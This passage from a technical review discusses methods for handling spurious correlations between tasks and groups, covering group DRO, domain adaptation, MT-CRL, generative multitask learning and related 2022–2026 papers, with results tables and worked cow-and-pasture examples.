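Most of the improvement seems to come from balancing the gradients. With fixed equal weights, the average over the four groups was 79.2%. Choosing the weights by the first term alone lowered it to 77.3%, while using only the second term, an existing method, raised it to 82.3%. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) similarly considers all the groups, not only the worst one.

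It isn't clear that any one way of choosing weights is best when there are several biases. On UrbanCars, accuracy with both cues mismatched was 28.4% for ERM, 75.2% for group DRO, 80.0% for upweighting, 87.6% for the new method and about 90.8% for Li, Evtimov and colleagues' separate final layers. But on a digit dataset with two colour biases, group DRO did best, scoring 52.3% on the rarest group, compared with 48.1% for the new method and 37.1% for upweighting.

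Kim, Kang and colleagues also evaluated the MultiCelebA models on a third bias, whether the person's mouth was slightly open, which had no labels in training. On images that contradict all three biases, accuracy was 11.1% for ERM, 61.4% for group DRO and 70.0% for their new method. This is consistent with the Whac-A-Mole result, since accuracy on UrbanCars also rose when both cues were mismatched. The harm on UrbanCars appeared when only the unlabelled cue was misleading, and the published three-bias results don't report the equivalent group separately.

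### Adapting to a new domain

Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of the groups in its training data, but it doesn't use unlabelled data from the target domain. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine the two ideas. Their uncertainty set contains the target distributions that satisfy two conditions:

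- The probability of each label for a given input is a mixture of the probabilities estimated from several sources, with mixture weights β within a distance ε₂ of equal weights.
- The features of each target input lie within a distance ε₁ of the observed ones.

Suppose classifiers from three sources give an image a 90%, 80% and 70% probability of showing a waterbird. If the mixture weights can take any value, the true probability could be anywhere between 70% and 90%. For that image alone, predicting 70% gives the lowest worst-case log loss, so disagreement between the sources makes the final classifier less confident.

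Each round of training moves the features of target images in the direction that increases the loss, gives more weight to the sources where the current classifier has a higher loss, and then updates the classifier to reduce the resulting loss.

Despite the paper's title, every experiment used a single source domain. The researchers drew ten random samples from it, each a fifth of its size, and treated them as separate sources. In the tests on spurious correlations, the source contained each dataset's three larger groups, and the target was the smallest group. The figures are accuracies on the target.

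| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Alignment with a domain discriminator | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO on the source | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| New method, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| New method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with labelled target data | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

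The new method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label. The researchers chose ε₁ and ε₂ for these results using ten labelled target examples per class. Without those labels, the gains were 34.9, 40.5 and 4.0 points. On coloured MNIST, the method still misclassified more than 92% of examples.

Five of the nine adaptation methods did worse on Waterbirds than training without target data, and all nine did worse on CelebA. Kim, Jo and colleagues attribute this to methods matching spurious attributes across domains instead of core features, and to the spurious correlation making pseudolabels wrong.

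The label proportions may also explain much of the damage. On Waterbirds, all 56 target training images show waterbirds on land, while only 22% of the source images show waterbirds. As in the estuary example, if the features matched exactly, a classifier that was perfect on the source would be limited to 22% accuracy on the target.

A target with only one label also makes the gains harder to interpret, because a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%, and the main results don't give accuracy on the other groups. However, the scores might be for the worst of all four groups, in which case always giving the same answer wouldn't help. This is possible because the two figures for group DRO with labelled target data, on Waterbirds and CelebA, match the worst-group accuracies reported by Jo and colleagues.

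It is also unclear why the random samples should help here. The paper's justification applies when the target contains the same groups as the source in different proportions. In these tests, the source has no examples from the target group, so none of the ten samples can contain a labelled waterbird on land. Tests with several real source domains and a target containing every class would be more informative.

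### Language models with several domains

Recent work on language models uses group DRO to divide training among skills or problem types. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model to imitate three larger ones that specialise in mathematics, code and following instructions, respectively. For each domain, the loss is the KL divergence between the small model's predictions and the specialist's.

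Plain group DRO had three problems in one training run. First, the domain with the highest loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, often because of noise. Second, the code loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, which raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed high until training ended. Third, some domains naturally have larger losses than others. With raw losses, code eventually got all the training, while instruction-following, which had deteriorated most from its own best level, got almost none.

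The temporary rise had a lasting effect because group DRO calculates each new weight by multiplying the previous one by a factor that grows with the group's loss. With a step size of 0.02, for instance, a single loss of 30 multiplies a group's weight by e^0.6, or about 1.8, before rescaling, and the algorithm has no later step that reverses this increase.

Chen and colleagues' method limits the influence of extreme losses, responds less to differences that could be noise, and measures how far each domain has fallen from its own best level. The last change addresses the weakness that Michel and colleagues found with hard languages. Chen and colleagues report that their method ranked first on most of six benchmarks.

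Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, define groups by difficulty instead. They sort mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and update the groups as it improves. One version gives more weight to high-loss groups, and another has the model make more attempts at harder problems. Averaged across three model sizes, the two versions raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 10.6% and 10.1% respectively, in relative terms.

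Grouping examples by difficulty can help a model learn from hard problems, but it may not separate examples that contradict a spurious correlation from the rest. *RobustDebias* (2026) is closer to the original purpose of group DRO. It uses the method to reduce bias in language models, with groups such as text about gender or religion.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests all three steps, in which an extra objective makes a model rely more on a spurious feature, accuracy falls on a new dataset, and group-robust training restores it. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* covers the first two steps on artificial data, but proposes a remedy other than group-robust training. Compton and colleagues tested a remedy, but they had added a second hospital's data instead of a new objective, and their test images came from the same two hospitals.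 The studies of several biases start with a spurious correlation already present in a single task's data.

A direct test would compare models trained on cow recognition alone with models trained on both cow and scene recognition, using the same photographs. Each kind of model would be trained in three ways, with ordinary weights, equal cell weights or group DRO, and tested on a separately collected dataset where cows and pastures are less closely linked. If the scene task causes extra reliance on the background, group-robust training should improve the two-task model more than the single-task one.

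## Can the spurious link between tasks be removed directly?

Group-robust training changes how much each example or group counts, while two methods from 2022 act on the link between the tasks' labels. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* proposes MT-CRL (multi-task causal representation learning), which splits the encoder into modules and discourages each task from using modules that help only while the labels stay linked. Generative multitask learning does not change the trained network, but corrects its predictions for how often the labels occur together.

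### Modules and a table of which task uses them

MT-CRL replaces the single shared encoder with several smaller ones, called modules. Hu and colleagues used eight. A table A, with a row for each task and a column for each module, sets how strongly each task uses each module, from 0 to 1. The head for task t receives Σ_i A_ti · Φ_i(x), where Φ_i(x) is the output of module i. In the cow example, one module would ideally describe the animal and another the background, and the row for the cow task would have a zero in the background column.

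Ordinary training has no particular reason to find that arrangement, so the method adds four penalties to the task losses:

- A decorrelation penalty on correlations between the outputs of different modules.
- A sparsity penalty on the size of the entries in A, which shrinks the ones a task doesn't need.
- A balance penalty that applies when the tasks together rely on only a few modules.
- An invariance penalty that applies when the gradients of a task's loss with respect to its row of A differ between environments.

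An environment is a part of the data where the labels may be more or less strongly linked than in other parts. The invariance penalty is the variance of the gradients across environments. Training holds the heads fixed for this penalty, because a complex head could otherwise reduce the gradients to zero while still using the spurious module.

A small calculation shows how this can remove the background. Suppose one module outputs the animal feature Fa from the earlier cow example and the other outputs the pasture feature Fb. The model predicts the cow label as w·Fa + v·Fb, with squared loss. If the labels agree on 90% of the training examples and 50% of the examples in a second environment, the invariance penalty is

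0.64 · [(1 − w)² + v²]

The penalty gets smaller as v approaches zero. Without it, the best weights for the training data are w = 0.40 and v = 0.24. With the penalty multiplied by 5, the value Hu and colleagues chose, they are w = 0.80 and v = 0.03. This lowers accuracy on the training distribution from 89% to 85%, but raises it from 67% to 83% on a dataset where the labels agree only 10% of the time.

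The factor 0.64 is the squared difference between the two environments' label correlations (0.8 and 0). If the labels agreed equally often in both environments, the factor would be zero and the penalty would have no effect. MT-CRL therefore needs data in which the link between the tasks changes, but it doesn't need anyone to identify the spurious feature.

### Results on five benchmarks

The table shows the improvement over plain multi-task training, averaged over the tasks in each benchmark. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to learn features on which the same head is optimal in every environment.

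| Method | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient surgery | +4.5% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +2.1% | +7.4% | +3.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | +5.0% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +0.6% | −0.1% | +1.4% |
| MT-CRL without the invariance penalty | +5.9% | +0.2% | +3.2% | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.0% |
| MT-CRL | +8.1% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +2.8% | +8.2% | +5.5% |

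MT-CRL did best on every benchmark, and the invariance penalty accounts for 2.5 points of its average gain. But gradient surgery, which isn't designed to remove spurious correlations, gained more than twice as much as invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to remove them. A better score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a spurious link.

MT-CRL's lead over gradient surgery is also small on two of the real datasets. It scored 19.81 on labelling indoor scenes in NYUv2, and gradient surgery scored 19.64. The detailed results for NYUv2, CityScape and Taskonomy have no error bars.

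Hu and colleagues tested the other penalties on Multi-MNIST, where the full method reached an accuracy of 0.915 and plain multi-task training reached 0.846. Accuracy was 0.882 without the decorrelation penalty and 0.891 without both the sparsity and balance penalties. Removing only sparsity gave 0.903 and only balance 0.908, but the error bars are about 0.02, so these two drops could be noise. The number of modules mattered more. Accuracy was 0.824 with one module, which leaves no choice of modules for each task, and 0.897 with two. It peaked at eight modules and fell to 0.882 with 128 modules of one number each.

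When the labels are linked, the decorrelation penalty discourages the division the method is meant to find. In the cow example, Fa and Fb have a correlation of 0.4 in the training data. The animal module can remove this correlation by outputting Fa − 0.4·Fb, but a cow head that used only this module would then treat pasture as evidence against a cow. The ablation suggests that the penalty did more good than harm on Multi-MNIST, but that may not hold where the link is stronger.

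### Validation data as the second environment

Few multi-task datasets come divided into environments, so Hu and colleagues used the training set as one environment and the validation set as the other. The two sets differ in ways that might change the link between tasks, such as the date of a film rating or the city in a street scene. MT-CRL's task losses used only the training set, but its invariance penalty also used the validation labels.

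To compensate, they added the validation examples to the training data of the competing methods. This gives every method access to the same labels, but the competing methods mix a small validation set into a much larger training set, which only dilutes the spurious link, whereas MT-CRL compares the two sets directly. That comparison is the idea behind MT-CRL, so its advantage isn't unfair, but a developer whose validation data come from the training distribution wouldn't have that advantage.

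The tuning also favoured MT-CRL somewhat. The researchers chose general settings, such as the learning rate, using plain multi-task training and kept them for every method. They then tuned MT-CRL's four penalty weights on the Multi-MNIST validation set and reused them on the other datasets. Tuning doesn't seem to explain most of the gain on Multi-MNIST, since an arbitrary set of penalty weights still gave an accuracy of 0.904.

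The comparison doesn't include group DRO or balancing by task labels. On Multi-MNIST, balancing couldn't have removed the link completely, because the test pairs of digits never occur in training and reweighting can't add missing pairs. On the other datasets, balancing would have been a useful test of whether modules are needed.

The earlier case study of children's films, where one module of the plain model was harmful on the validation data, has a related weakness. With MT-CRL, none of the modules was harmful on that data, and the module assigned to children's films responded to title words such as "Alice" and "Jungle". But the invariance penalty had used the same validation labels to make the modules behave consistently, so the same check on the test set would have been more convincing.

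### How one label affects predictions of the other

Makino, Geras and Cho take a different approach in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*. They begin with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

```
        u
      ↙   ↘
     y     y′
      ↘   ↙
        x
```

The main label is y, the auxiliary label is y′, the image is x, and u is the label-label confounder. In one example, u is the season, which leads people to wear hats and scarves together but doesn't otherwise change how an indoor photograph looks.

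An ordinary main head predicts y from x without conditioning on y′, which leaves open the path y ← u → y′ → x. In the cow example, grass in the image suggests a pasture, which makes a cow more likely only because of the confounder u. If u changes, p(y | x) changes too, even though cows and pastures still look the same.

Knowing y′ blocks this path. Once we know that a photograph shows a pasture, the grass provides no further information about u. The probability of the image given both labels, p(x | y, y′), therefore does not depend on u. Makino and colleagues propose choosing the pair of labels that maximizes it.

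Estimating the probability of a whole image is difficult, but Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | y, y′) = log p(y, y′ | x) + log p(x) − log p(y, y′)

The term log p(x) is the same for every pair of labels, so it can't affect the choice. The researchers then make two changes for practical reasons. They replace p(y, y′ | x) with the product of the two heads' ordinary predictions, and they multiply the last term by a strength a between 0 and 1:

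score(y, y′) = log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − a · log p(y, y′)

The developer estimates p(y, y′) by counting how often each pair occurs in the training data. The correction raises the scores of rare pairs, and the model outputs the y from the highest-scoring pair. At a = 0, this is the ordinary prediction.

Choosing a value for a amounts to guessing the target's label proportions, because it assumes that each label pair's share of the target data is proportional to p(y, y′)^(1−a). If cow and pasture labels agree 90% of the time in training, a = 0.5 corresponds to 75% agreement in the target and a = 1 to 50%. No allowed value corresponds to a reversed link.

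### Correcting the cow on the beach

The photograph of the slightly blurred cow on a beach had Fa = 0.5 and Fb = −2. With weights learned at 90% agreement, the best predictor gives a 26% probability of a cow and a 4% probability of a pasture. The scores for the four pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Share of training data | Score at a = 0 | Score at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, pasture | 45% | −4.61 | −3.81 |
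| Cow, no pasture | 5% | −1.39 | 1.61 |
| No cow, pasture | 5% | −3.56 | −0.57 |
| No cow, no pasture | 45% | −0.34 | 0.46 |

Without the correction, "no cow, no pasture" scores highest. Once a exceeds about 0.48, the prediction changes to the right answer, "cow, no pasture", and it remains correct at full strength.

The correction can also overshoot. For a photograph with weak evidence for both labels (Fa = 0.2 and Fb = 0.3), the ordinary model gives each label a probability of about 71%. At a = 1, "no cow, pasture" gets the highest score, although the animal looks more like a cow than not. The true joint probability p(y, y′ | x) is higher for pairs that usually occur together, and subtracting log p(y, y′) cancels that increase. The product of the two separate predictions leaves out much of the increase, so the full correction subtracts too much.

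The next table gives the accuracy on the cow label, with the exact version using the true joint probability.

| Share of examples on which the labels agree | No correction | Full correction with the product | Exact full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 89% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 78% | 83% | 84% |
| 10% | 68% | 86% | 84% |

The exact version ignores the background, so its accuracy never changes. The practical version uses the background in the opposite direction on ambiguous images, which improves accuracy if the link reverses but lowers it by nine points on familiar data.

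### People, rooms and a known answer

Makino and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first, Attributes of People, contains 8,035 photographs, and they used three pairs of yes-or-no labels: hat and long sleeves, long hair and hat, and glasses and hat. From the second, Taskonomy, they took about 549,000 training images of indoor scenes. The two tasks were classifying objects into 100 kinds and rooms into 64 kinds.

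They simulated new datasets by weighting the test images to change the proportions of the label pairs. They measured the severity of each shift by comparing how the pairs ranked by frequency before and after, with scores from 1 (same ranking) to −1 (reversed). The more severe the shift, the higher the best value of a and the larger the gain over ordinary prediction. Across all the experiments, this score and the best a had a correlation of −0.847. One exception was the pairing of long sleeves as the main task with hats as the auxiliary task, where the accuracy of ordinary prediction rose as the measured shift became more severe.

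The results were similar for networks that shared an encoder, two networks trained completely separately, and a network that predicted both clothing labels jointly. The separate networks benefited even though neither had trained on the other's labels, which supports the earlier argument that the link is in the data and can affect a single-task model. The joint network doesn't use the product of separate predictions, so its similar results suggest that overshooting wasn't a large problem on the clothing labels.

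In these main results, however, the researchers chose a with knowledge of the test distribution. They acknowledge this and treat the choice of a as a separate problem. For each level of severity, they picked the value with the highest test accuracy. Since the options included a = 0, which gives ordinary prediction, the method could never do worse than ordinary prediction. The simulation also keeps the images within each label pair unchanged, as the method assumes, whereas a new city or hospital usually changes the images too.

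For developers who don't know the test distribution, they suggest deciding how much accuracy on familiar validation data to give up, then using the largest a that stays within that limit. With this heuristic, a small loss on familiar data brought clear gains under severe shifts, except in the anomalous pairing. The largest gain, about 20%, was for predicting long hair with hats as the auxiliary task. But choosing the limit still requires guessing how the test distribution will differ. If the link became stronger in the target, the correction would make predictions worse, and accuracy on the familiar validation data wouldn't reveal this.

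### Estimating the new link from unlabelled data

If the developer knows the target's label proportions q(y, y′), they don't need to choose a value for a. The correction becomes −log p(y, y′) + log q(y, y′). *Beyond Invariance* (2022) estimates those proportions from unlabelled target data, treating each combination of a label and a spurious attribute as one class. It uses expectation–maximisation, which starts with a guess at the proportions and uses it to calculate each target example's probability of belonging to each class. The average probability for each class becomes the next guess at its proportion, and the calculation repeats until the estimates stabilise.

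This lets a model use the link in whichever direction it holds. In the cow example, a predictor adjusted for the labels agreeing only 10% of the time would treat a beach as evidence for a cow and reach 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for one that ignored the background. *Beyond Invariance* reports this pattern on coloured digits and chest X-rays. The adapted models outperformed models trained to ignore the attribute, and did best when the link was strong in either direction. As in generative multitask learning, the correction relies on images within each class looking the same in both domains.

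### What each method has to know

| Method | Labels for training | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO or equal cell weights | Main label and spurious attribute on the same examples | Some examples of every combination |
| MT-CRL | Each task's own labels, possibly on different examples | Two environments in which the link differs |
| Generative multitask learning | Both labels on enough examples to count the pairs | A guess at how far the link will weaken |
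| *Beyond Invariance* | Main label and spurious attribute on the same examples | Unlabelled target data |

When every photograph has both a cow label and a pasture label, the auxiliary labels already serve as group labels. Generative multitask learning then uses the same counts as balancing by task labels. Makino and colleagues note that weighting each training example by 1/p(y, y′)^a could in principle achieve the same robustness. Correcting at prediction time instead lets the developer change a without retraining.

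The method also has the same trouble with rare label combinations. The two Taskonomy tasks have 6,400 possible label pairs, with an average of about 86 training images each. A pair that never occurs would get an infinite bonus, so the researchers add a small made-up count to every pair. Even with an added count of one, an unseen pair would get a bonus of about 13 at a = 1, compared with 4.6 for a pair that makes up 1% of the data. The problem gets worse with more tasks, and the researchers name this as the main obstacle to using the method with many tasks.

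MT-CRL is the only one of these methods that could remove a link nobody has noticed. The others need labels for the spurious attribute, so they would miss an unlabelled watermark or scanner mark.

### Later work

Müller and Berens (2026) ran the closest later test in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks on two tasks whose labels agreed in 95% of the training images. The encoder's output had one part for each task, and some versions added a penalty on statistical dependence between the parts. On chest X-rays, the tasks were to detect effusion and predict the patient's sex. On retinal scans, they were to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and recognise an artificial image distortion.

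The table shows main-task AUC (%) on test sets where the labels were unrelated or the link was reversed. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence.

| Training | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, no link | Retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-task training | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Balancing the label pairs | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
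| Balancing and distance correlation | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| Mutual information penalty | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |

Balancing alone recovered nearly all the lost performance on X-rays. Adding the distance correlation penalty raised the score on the reversed retinal scans by 8 points, but the score for balancing alone varied by 9 points between runs. The mutual information penalty worked well without balancing, though training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for balancing.

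Distance correlation alone did poorly on X-rays, which fits the earlier objection to decorrelating modules. If two labels agree 95% of the time, features that predict them well can't be independent, so the penalty works against accuracy. Balancing removes the conflict by making the labels independent first. This doesn't explain why the mutual information penalty succeeded without balancing.

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link. On artificial digits, none of the methods helped much until the link reached about 85%, and on retinal scans the gains began at 90% to 93%. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The study has no single-task baseline, so it shows how to repair a two-task model but not whether the second task caused the damage.

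In *CORE-MTL*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) cite MT-CRL but divide the features differently. One set, meant to capture content such as shapes and objects, is shared by all the task heads. A second set, meant to capture lighting and texture, goes only to a network that reconstructs the image. During training, they combine the content of one image with the lighting and texture of another and require the predictions to stay the same. They also prove that, in a simple linear model, adjusting gradients can't remove all of the extra error in a new domain if the encoder mixes the two kinds of feature.

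They trained on frames from a computer game and tested on real street scenes. Their method's average error in estimating depth was 0.098, compared with 0.135 for equally weighted tasks and 0.113 for the best competing method. Its score for labelling the scene was 0.544, barely above the 0.541 for equal weights. Gradient surgery scored 0.505, so its advantage in Hu and colleagues' experiments didn't carry over to this test.

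*CORE-MTL* doesn't solve the cow problem. The scene head needs the pasture, so the pasture counts as shared content, and the cow head still receives it. The theory also assumes that content and appearance are independent, which rules out a spurious link between them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes often break this assumption. In an extra test, they gave each class a fixed colour in training and changed the colours in the target domain. Their method still did best.

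Other papers apply the idea of a label-label confounder to other settings. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023) extends the two-task result to meta-learning, where a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. *ORCA* (2025) applies the idea to recommendation systems that predict whether people will click on an item and how long they will spend on it. It gives more weight to examples where the click prediction is accurate but the time prediction is not, on the hypothesis that the spurious link affects these most, although the time may simply be hard to predict for some of them.

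*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) argues that spurious links can be useful. If a model explicitly represents which features are causal and which are spurious for each task, and the data vary enough, it can recover the underlying features except for their order and scale. The pasture feature, for example, would be causal for the scene task and spurious for the cow task, and that difference helps separate it from the animal. The paper supports this with artificial data and two datasets of materials and molecules.
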